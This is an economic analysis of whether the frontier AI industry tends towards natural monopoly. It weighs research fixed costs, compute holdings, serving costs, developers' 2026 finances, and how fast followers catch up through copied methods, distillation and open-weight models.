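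A bigger market reduces the cost advantage of having fewer companies. At 100 billion units, a single company's average cost is $2.10, while two equal companies each have an average cost of $2.20, only 5 per cent more. Ten companies could each sell 10 billion units at an average cost of $3. If the research cost stayed at $10 billion, the rapid growth in demand for AI would allow more firms to compete.

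### When research budgets grow with the market

But the cost of research may rise as the market grows. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton argued that firms choose how much to spend on making their products more attractive, and that a bigger market gives them a reason to spend more. An improvement that wins over one customer in twenty brings in ten times as much money in a market ten times the size. As each firm spends more on improvements, its rivals have to match it or lose customers, so the growth in revenue pays for larger budgets instead of more firms.

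A simple model shows how much this matters. Let S be what customers spend in a year and F what each firm spends on research. If the firms are identical and new ones keep entering until profits only just cover research, one standard account of competition gives

number of firms = √(S ÷ F)

With $90 billion of sales and a research cost of $10 billion, the market has room for three firms. If sales quadruple and the research cost stays the same, it has room for six. If the research cost quadruples as well, it still has room for only three.

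Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Where firms advertised little, as in salt and sugar, the leaders tended to have smaller shares in bigger national markets. Where they advertised heavily, as in soft drinks and breakfast cereals, a few firms kept large shares even in the biggest markets. His *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) extended the argument to research, with an important exception. Makers of flow meters, which measure how fast a liquid or gas moves through a pipe, spend a lot on research, but no small group of firms dominates the market. Different types of meter suit different uses, so a firm that perfects one type doesn't win the customers who need another.

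The AI industry looks more likely to become concentrated than the flow meter industry, because a better general-purpose model appeals to programmers, lawyers and biologists at once. Customers also pay more for better models. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra, Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Fable 5.1, which it sells for demanding work, as for Sonnet 5.5.

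A much larger budget improves an AI company's models only modestly. Mertens and colleagues estimate that if one company trains a model with twice as much compute as a rival and their methods are equally good, its model will score about 56 per cent on an exam where the rival's scores 50. A difference of that size might not persuade many people to switch chatbots, but it could matter much more for an agent that has to get a long series of steps right. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task about 61 per cent of the time, compared with only 36 per cent if it gets each step right 98 per cent of the time. As customers give AI longer tasks, small differences in quality may therefore become more valuable, and so may the research that produces them.

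### The case for expecting concentration

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes several forces besides fixed costs that could concentrate the market. One is economies of scope, which means that a company can make two products together for less than it would cost to make them separately. A company that has paid for a general model can adapt it for legal work or customer service at a small extra cost, but a company that serves only lawyers has to recover the full cost of a model from them or rent one from another company.

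The leading companies also compete for the same scarce inputs. Chips are expensive, few people have trained the largest models, and a company with more chips can hire those people more easily. Data could add a feedback loop in which a company with more users learns from more conversations, improves its model and attracts still more users, until a small early lead becomes too large to overcome. Economists describe such a market as "tipping" towards one firm.

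The last force is the close ties between AI developers and cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to developers, invest in them, sell their models and build models of their own. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that more than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the three companies' marketplaces. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic reportedly gives them about half of its gross margin on these sales, a share that came to $360 million in 2025, or 8 per cent of its revenue. A new developer without such a partner would find it harder to get chips and reach large customers. But cloud companies' money and chips also helped OpenAI and Anthropic challenge Google, so these ties have added competitors too.

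The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made a similar case in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), and developed it with Ganesh Sitaraman in 2024. They compare AI with railways, which are expensive to build and cheap to use, and with social networks, which become more valuable as they gain users. The comparison matters in law because competition authorities mostly act against mergers and misconduct. If a company dominates because of its costs, stopping misconduct won't bring competitors back, and breaking the company up would mean paying for the same research several times. Governments have usually regulated such businesses as utilities instead. Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act early, because a company that already controlled the market would be better able to resist regulation.

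Korinek and Vipra's own account of the market shows that high fixed costs had not prevented competition by 2024. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them. People preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's about 55 per cent of the time and to Anthropic's, in fourth place, about 58 per cent. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

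One reason xAI could do this is that an AI model, unlike a railway, goes out of date within months. The leader has to pay for research again with every generation, so a newcomer with enough money can join the next round without having paid for the earlier ones. This depends on investors continuing to provide the money. Korinek and Vipra cite reports that developers' prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models, which was good for customers but left almost nothing from sales to fund research. Many competitors can survive for a few years while investors pay the fixed costs, but most of them may disappear when the investors want their money back.

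### Replies on research costs and user data

Goldstein and Salib accept that developing the world's best model takes an enormous investment and that only three or four companies do it reliably, but they deny that these companies make up the whole market. Other developers soon offer models about as good as the leaders' earlier ones, at a fraction of the cost and often free. If customers will accept a model six months behind the best, the relevant fixed cost is the cost of catching up, which is much lower.

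The strength of this reply depends on what customers will accept. The fivefold difference between Anthropic's prices suggests that many customers will pay much more for the best available model. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 5 per cent of second-quarter revenue. This is only weak evidence of pressure from competitors, because a company with falling costs might cut prices even without them.

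Goldstein and Salib's reply on user data is stronger. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more text written by people. Since then, reinforcement learning has become the most important method. Engineers build virtual environments for a model to practise in, which a new company can do without any users.

The recent history of OpenAI and Anthropic supports them. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, whereas Anthropic had about 40 million customers. Yet Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, which suggests that the number of users doesn't decide who has the best models. Sacra also notes that companies often use both developers' models and move work between them as new versions come out, which they could not do if they were locked in.

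The number of users may be a poor measure of useful data, though. A programmer who spends a day with a coding agent leaves a long record of what worked, and may be worth more to a developer than a thousand people asking for recipes. A company can also learn from its customers' work which environments are worth building. If a developer needs thousands of these environments, written by skilled engineers and run on expensive chips, its fixed costs rise. Goldstein and Salib's argument therefore weakens the comparison with social networks but slightly strengthens the comparison with railways.

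### How cheap it is to serve a customer

The natural monopoly argument usually assumes that running a model costs little compared with developing it, which was not obviously true in 2025. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year, and about half of its compute went to inference (running models), or roughly $8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's reported revenue as $13.07 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about 60 cents on inference for every dollar it earned, partly to serve people who used ChatGPT for free. Anthropic's ratio was almost the same, at $2.7 billion of inference for $4.5 billion of revenue. An ordinary software company spends a far smaller share of its revenue on serving customers.

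Even so, Anthropic would have had a lower cost per customer if it had been larger. It spent $9.7 billion in total. If it had served twice as many customers and only its inference cost had doubled, its cost per customer would have been 36 per cent lower. If staff and all other costs except research compute had doubled too, it would still have been 21 per cent lower. A high cost per unit reduces the advantage of size, but the advantage disappears only if the cost per unit rises as the company grows.

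Serving customers has since become much cheaper relative to what they pay. Downing's figures for the first half of 2026 imply that Anthropic spent less than $3 billion serving customers, or less than 18 cents per dollar of its $16.3 billion revenue. A competitor with the same prices but a tenth of the customers would have had only a tenth as much left for research.

In the short run, even the cost of serving customers is partly fixed. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that pays for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. Anthropic usually contracts for computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so serving an extra customer costs almost nothing while it has spare chips. When all the chips are in use, it has to turn customers away, take chips from its researchers or rent more at a high price, as it did in the third quarter of 2026.

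These rising prices can make rapid growth expensive for one company. They don't necessarily favour having more companies, because two companies serving the same customers would need at least as many chips between them. But a company that can't get enough chips leaves some customers for its rivals, however low its average cost might have been.

Outsiders can't yet calculate the average cost of a unit of AI service. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public, doesn't give the number of tokens its models processed or the cost of each. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that American oil producers have to report their output and average cost per barrel, and want similar rules for AI companies. With such figures from several developers, economists could check directly whether the larger ones have lower costs.

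### Compute at the five largest developers

Epoch AI's estimates cover all the computing power each developer used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
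| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

No company was far ahead. OpenAI had less than three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, and the estimated ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most. The order can also change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. That was about 54 per cent of OpenAI's total, and the figure had risen to 68 per cent a year later.

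The estimate for OpenAI is more reliable than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI published the electrical capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI got almost the same result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents, when it worked from OpenAI's cloud spending. The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in the figure, which looks high given that Anthropic's cloud spending was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them, which could explain the gap. A single group of Amazon data centres in Indiana, built for Anthropic, supplied about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so the total is at least plausible.

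Epoch AI has a different problem with Google and Meta, which own far more chips than their AI laboratories use and don't say exactly how they divide them. Meta needs many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram and Facebook. It could move some of those chips to its AI laboratory without buying anything, an option that OpenAI and Anthropic don't have.

### What research costs large and small companies

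Size makes an obvious difference to how heavily research weighs on a company's finances. Epoch AI divided the spending of Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into categories:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500 million | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total spending | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |
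| Research and development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

For every dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent 91 cents on research and development compute, MiniMax spent $2.68 and Z.ai spent $6.78. These differences are consistent with research being largely a fixed cost. But young companies often spend heavily before they have many customers, so age may explain some of the gap. The figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from published accounts, while Anthropic's come from press reports.

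A small company can also take encouragement from the same figures. Z.ai spent $183 million on research and development compute in half a year, less than a tenth of Anthropic's rate. A company can evidently stay in the business for that much if it doesn't need the best model. By Denain and Wu's estimates, most of that money goes on work before the final training run, so a company that already knows which methods work could save a large part of it.

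Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show the fixed cost spreading over more and more sales. The table combines figures from Sacra, Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and derives the missing ones from them:

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
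|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3.0 billion | about $0.70 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Over the three quarters, revenue grew more than eightfold and spending on compute about threefold. The ratio of revenue to compute spending fell in the third quarter, mostly because of the expensive short-term chips. Some of the earlier improvement may have come from more efficient models or a better choice of products, which would have helped a smaller company too.

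Sutton's theory predicts that research budgets will grow with the market. Anthropic's has grown, though more slowly than its sales. If nearly all the compute that did not serve customers went to research, the company spent about $6 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, roughly three times the 2025 rate. Revenue ran at seven times the 2025 rate, so spending on research compute fell from about 90 per cent of revenue to less than 40 per cent. Evidence from one company over 18 months is not conclusive, especially as Anthropic was also gaining market share. But competition does not appear to be pushing research budgets up fast enough to absorb all the new revenue.

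The budgets are still far beyond most companies. A newcomer would have had to spend about $12 billion a year to match Anthropic's research compute in early 2026, and that amount is rising. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Its reported costs in 2025 were already $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says the largest developers' plans cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their profits and possibly beyond what they can raise from investors. Using Anthropic as an example, it concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop them. That conclusion doesn't extend to new companies. A developer with $17 billion of quarterly revenue will probably be able to pay the rent on a data centre that a cloud company builds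 for it, but the cloud company would take a much bigger risk on a developer with hardly any customers.

Anthropic has promised to pay for computing power long into the future. Of its $895 billion in commitments, about half falls due before 2031 and almost all the rest by 2045, according to Sacra. Rijo reports that $121 billion of this is for Google's cloud. The first version of the prospectus listed $630 billion in contracts, of which about 70 per cent by value were non-cancellable. If demand disappoints, Anthropic will still have to pay for the chips and will have a strong reason to cut prices to keep them in use. Lower prices would hurt smaller competitors, but commitments this large could also ruin Anthropic.

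### Chips, clouds, models and applications

A few firms can dominate one part of the AI industry while another stays competitive. Chip makers sell to the companies that build data centres, those companies rent computing power to AI developers, and developers sell their models to people and to firms that build applications with them.

Chips are probably the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of all the AI computing power sold by then. Google and Amazon design their own chips, which gives developers an alternative, and Anthropic uses both. But the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips for all three designers, so a developer that switches from Nvidia to Google still relies on the same factories. TSMC in turn depends on a single Dutch company, ASML,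 for the machines that print the finest patterns.

Chip ownership is somewhat less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from several companies, including Oracle and CoreWeave, which compete with the three largest cloud companies. OpenAI used to depend mainly on Microsoft, which received close to half of OpenAI's spending in 2025, but OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon.

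Because AI developers rent computing power, most of the capital spending in AI, which is approaching $1 trillion a year, appears in the cloud companies' accounts. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. Renting makes it easier to start an AI company because the founders don't have to build a data centre first. But the leading developers are now moving away from pure renting. Anthropic has agreed to lease $161 billion worth of equipment from Broadcom over five years, and a small company would struggle to get such a deal.

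Epoch AI thinks the five large developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power in December 2025. They used an estimated total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of 12 to 16 million in operation. The rest goes to running smaller developers' models and open-weight models, generating images and video, selecting what people see on social media, and supporting work in biology and robotics.

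This makes it unlikely that a few developers have bought so many chips that nobody else can get any. But the other chips are already in use, so a new developer has to outbid their current users, and the companies with the most revenue can bid the most. In 2026 SpaceX began renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, so the developer that had been fifth-largest the previous December became a supplier to two of its competitors. SpaceX is also expanding its own data centres and may still compete at the front. But if other developers decide that they can earn more by renting out their chips than by training models, the number of companies at the front could fall even without mergers.

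The market for AI models looks more concentrated if only the best models count. Goldstein and Salib find three or four companies at the very front, but many more offer models that would have been among the best not long before. Sales to businesses are probably more concentrated than one would expect from the number of available models, because a few developers earn most of the money.

Applications are harder to measure because they range from coding tools to hospital software. Thousands of firms make them, and a firm can start with a rented model and few chips. Its main worry is that the model's developer may start selling the same thing. When Anthropic released a product for lawyers, it began competing with Spellbook, a company that used Claude to review contracts. Spellbook then moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has built its own model on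 top of an open-weight one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Application companies can protect themselves in these ways only while several developers offer models good enough for their customers.

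## How quickly competitors can copy a leader

The number of developers that can offer good models depends partly on spillovers, which are research that competitors can use without paying its full cost. Knowledge spreads through published papers, through researchers who change jobs, and through the models themselves, which customers can query and sometimes download. How much a follower saves varies widely among these routes, and it still has to obtain chips separately.

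### Published methods and departing staff

A company that adopts a method from a paper avoids paying for the research behind it, including the ideas that failed. Z.ai did this when it built GLM-5 with DeepSeek's "sparse attention", which reduces the computation needed to process long texts by using only their most relevant parts. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai still had to train the model on 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes how Z.ai later modified the method so that GLM-5.2 could handle longer texts.

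Papers rarely mention failed experiments, but a researcher who joins a competitor remembers them and can save the new employer months of repeating them. That employer still has to pay for chips and match other companies' salaries. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even adjusted for differences in prices, the American salaries are about twice as high. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral, but others move from universities and smaller companies to the richest ones.

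### Rebuilding a method known to work

Even if a company keeps its method secret, competitors can see from its results that a problem can be solved, and they may then put much more effort into solving it. When Google DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2 in late 2020, outsiders learned only the general outline of its design. Knowing that the approach could work, a small academic team worked out the details itself and built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a measure of how closely predictions match real protein structures, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and Ho estimates that it took about half as much compute.

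Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same benchmark scores 4.3 months later, according to *How far behind are open models*. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses very roughly that o1 took ten times as many. Ho has also heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

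These intervals make copying look a little faster than it was, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. The American government also alleges that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the output of American models, so DeepSeek may not have rebuilt o1's abilities entirely through its own work.

### Training on a leader's answers

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to answer in the same way. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek did it openly with R1, using about 800,000 of its answers to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table shows their scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

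| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model almost matched R1 on MATH but scored 22 percentage points lower on GPQA. Ho found that distillation reduced the training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and more than a hundred on MATH, so a single figure for the savings would be misleading.

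Ho tentatively estimates that distillation gives a several-fold saving across a wide range of tasks. One of his examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it can account for at most a sixfold saving. Another example is GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI probably distilled from GPT-5. People comparing the two models' answers preferred the full model only about 56 per cent of the time, although small models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

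The answers can be very cheap. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. At the $4.40 per million that Z.ai charges for GLM-5.2's output, they would cost about $18,000, and even ten times that would be trivial next to the cost of a large training run. But the follower also needs a capable model to train on the answers, and it has to do much of the reinforcement learning itself, because a model learning to reason across many kinds of task typically needs to practise them as well as imitate someone else's solutions.

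### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named those four companies, along with StepFun and Z.ai, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

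Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China's government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI. The American side also accepts distillation as a legitimate technique. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), it considers the Chinese campaigns theft because of their volume and targeting.

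Anthropic can see its own customers' traffic, so its evidence that the campaigns took place is probably good. How much the campaigns helped is much less clear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how large a role distillation plays in Chinese AI. Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, if each of 10 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens. That is 25 times as much as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models, so it could well have improved MiniMax's models noticeably. But it is less than half a per cent of the text Z.ai used to train GLM-5, and a developer has to get the rest elsewhere.

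The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the original R1, so they could only have helped with later versions.

The agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Even if their accusations are right, DeepSeek may have paid very little for that data. The large expense was the American companies' research on the models that produced it, and a copier avoids that expense.

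### Downloading a finished model

An open-weight model saves a competitor almost all the cost of developing its own. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.2 lets anyone download the model, change it and sell services based on it. A company that does this still pays for the chips to run the model and for any further training.

Running costs can be low too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares what models cost to run in a simulated attack on a company network. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far in the attack as the others.

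A company doesn't learn how to build the next model by downloading one, though. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data for GLM-5.2 or the methods specific to it. A company that relies on downloads also depends on developers continuing to give models away, and developers can change their policies. Meta argued for open models in 2024 and has since moved towards closed ones, while the Chinese company Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek released R1. Alibaba gives away most of its models but keeps the best ones closed.

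### How long it takes with a tenth of the compute

Suppose a leader trains a model today and a competitor has only a tenth of the compute. The competitor can match the model once better methods and data have cut the compute required to a tenth. If its own compute stays the same, the wait is

months = 12 × log(10) ÷ log(annual gain in efficiency)

For an annual gain of 3, the logarithms are 1 and 0.477, and the answer is about 25 months. The last column of the table shows the wait if the competitor's compute also grows fourfold every year:

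| Annual gain in efficiency | Fixed compute | Compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 11 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

Studies of algorithmic progress give the lowest rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year. One is Epoch AI's finding that the compute required halves every eight months. That finding covers only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and other later stages.

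The two higher rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which covers models released between 2023 and 2025. It takes several scores on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score, tracks the models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach it. Across these scores, the compute required fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

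Part of the difference is real, because the higher rates include gains from later-stage training and distillation, both of which help a follower. They also include gains from reasoning models, which do well partly because they use more compute to answer each question. A company that copies a reasoning model saves on training but pays more each time a customer uses it.

The higher rates are also less reliable. At one score, the calculation gives a gain of 30,000-fold a year, and leaving that score out lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25. Newer models may also score higher on the index because their developers trained them for its tests. Readers of the analysis objected that some early models, such as xAI's Grok 3, used compute inefficiently and were therefore easy to beat. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16.

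After weighing other evidence, the author estimates a rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200. In the example with fixed compute, that range implies a wait of 5 to 40 months. One critic of the method forecast about 13-fold for the following year, closer to the author's estimate than to the older studies. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also considers a rate of tenfold or more possible.

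A small developer may not get the full benefit of even the older rate. As Forethought points out, much of the measured progress seems to have come from methods that help more as training runs grow, so a company that can't afford large runs would have gained less from them.

### Whether a six-month-old frontier is cheap

Goldstein and Salib base much of their case against natural monopoly on this kind of catching up. They argue that a follower can cheaply match the leader's model six months later because better methods keep lowering the cost of any given ability. Performance also rises slowly with compute, so a company that spends much less can still offer something nearly as good. The leader can therefore charge high prices only for what no cheaper model can do yet. They compare this to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months, so a second company can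 soon afford to compete with the first.

At that rate, however, six months is too short. If a model costs $100 million today and the cost halves every eight months, the model would still cost about $59 million in six months. With a 16-fold annual gain it would cost $25 million, and with a 60-fold gain $13 million. Their claim therefore depends on the faster rates, which include gains from distillation and other help from the leaders' own models.

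Goldstein and Salib's main example took longer than six months. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, and DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, for just over $5 million. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and V3 at the end of 2024, about 21 months later, though Goldstein and Salib put the gap at about a year. The training cost fell about 20-fold in those 21 months, or between five- and sixfold a year.

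The $5 million also covers only the final training run. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs on top of its $100 million too, and that anyone can now train a model as good as V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek has done the research. They are right about V3, but a company that wants to stay six months behind the leader has to keep doing research. If DeepSeek's final run took 12 to 23 per cent of its research and development compute, as Z.ai's and MiniMax's did, V3 cost between $24 million and $47 million in total, which is still much less than OpenAI paid for GPT-4's training alone.

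Whether a competitor's model is "nearly as good" also depends on the size of the gap. Mertens and colleagues estimate that when a leader's model scores 69 per cent on their exam, a model trained with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute scores about 50 per cent. Many customers would notice a difference of that size.

### Why the leader is no longer there

The example measures how long a competitor takes to reach the leader's current level, but the leader also improves during that time. Suppose both companies triple their efficiency and quadruple their compute every year. The smaller one reaches today's frontier after 11 months, when the leader can again do ten times as much. As long as these rates continue, the smaller company stays 11 months behind.

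Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, almost six months after OpenAI's GPT-5, and scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index of ability, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. In April the next version, Kimi K2.6, overtook GPT-5 with a score of 152. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.

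*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" lets more companies afford a given level of performance. The cost of training a program to classify 93 per cent of a standard set of images correctly fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" lets every company get more from the same budget. When efficiency doubles, a $10 million budget does what $20 million did before, and a $100 million budget does what $200 million did. New abilities therefore tend to appear first at the companies that spend most and become available to everybody later.

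Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant and that everyone can use the improved methods. In practice, leaders have increased their budgets and kept some methods secret, which helps them stay ahead.

Customers may stop caring about further improvements. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy, and a better one would have been of little use to a bank or a post office. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Once a leader reaches it, followers catch up on that task and stay level. Further improvements remain valuable where people pay to beat an opponent, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, because even a small advantage can decide the result.

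Goldstein and Salib's argument therefore works best for tasks where improving on an adequate model adds little. A company that needs to sort routine emails can use last year's model, so the leader can't charge it much. A company whose software has to work unsupervised for days may still find the best model available worth paying for.

### Whether copying makes up for a tenfold gap

Ho asks whether copying could let a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute compete at the frontier. He points out that a new method closes the gap only if it helps the smaller developer much more than the larger one. If both become twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

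Copying a leader's methods seems to fall well short of making up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. It would also still need to run its own experiments, as the budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai show. Ho cites an estimate from outside AI that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when firms with similar technology increase their research by 10 per cent. Market value is a poor measure of research progress, but the estimate gives little reason to expect other companies' research to replace that much compute.

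Large companies can also copy small ones. DeepSeek has published a form of attention that saves memory and a simpler form of reinforcement learning, and any leader with more chips can use both. Suppose a small company has 10 units of compute, a large one has 100, and the small company discovers a method that doubles what each unit can do. The small company can now do the work of 20 units, which narrows the gap from tenfold to fivefold until the large company finishes a training run with the same method. The large company can then do the work of 200 units, and the gap is tenfold again. If the method works better in larger models and triples what each of the large company's units can do, the gap grows to fifteenfold.

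To stay ahead of the leader for longer, the small company would have to keep the method secret, which is hard for a developer that publishes its work and gives its models away. Ho also thinks the compute-rich companies are more likely to make the big discoveries. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer-based language model, the main scaling laws and reasoning models.

Distillation is more one-sided because the company with the weaker model has more to learn, so Ho considers it the most promising route for a small company. He thinks it probably shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it, especially if leaders keep their best models to themselves. He concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, though he doesn't rule it out and says his evidence is limited.

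### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese developers, which generally have less compute than the American leaders, partly because of American export controls on chips. *How far behind are open models* repeated its analysis with only Chinese open models and found almost the same lag from mid-2024 onwards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several recent measurements, and others come from AISI and from a comparison of 17 benchmarks:

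| What the tests measured | Date | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Cyber ability | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
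| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber ability | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

A six-month lag here means the best open model performs about as well as the best closed model did six months earlier. These lags are similar to those in the example for a company whose compute is a tenth of the leader's and keeps growing. Lags can therefore be short even when the difference in compute is large and lasting.

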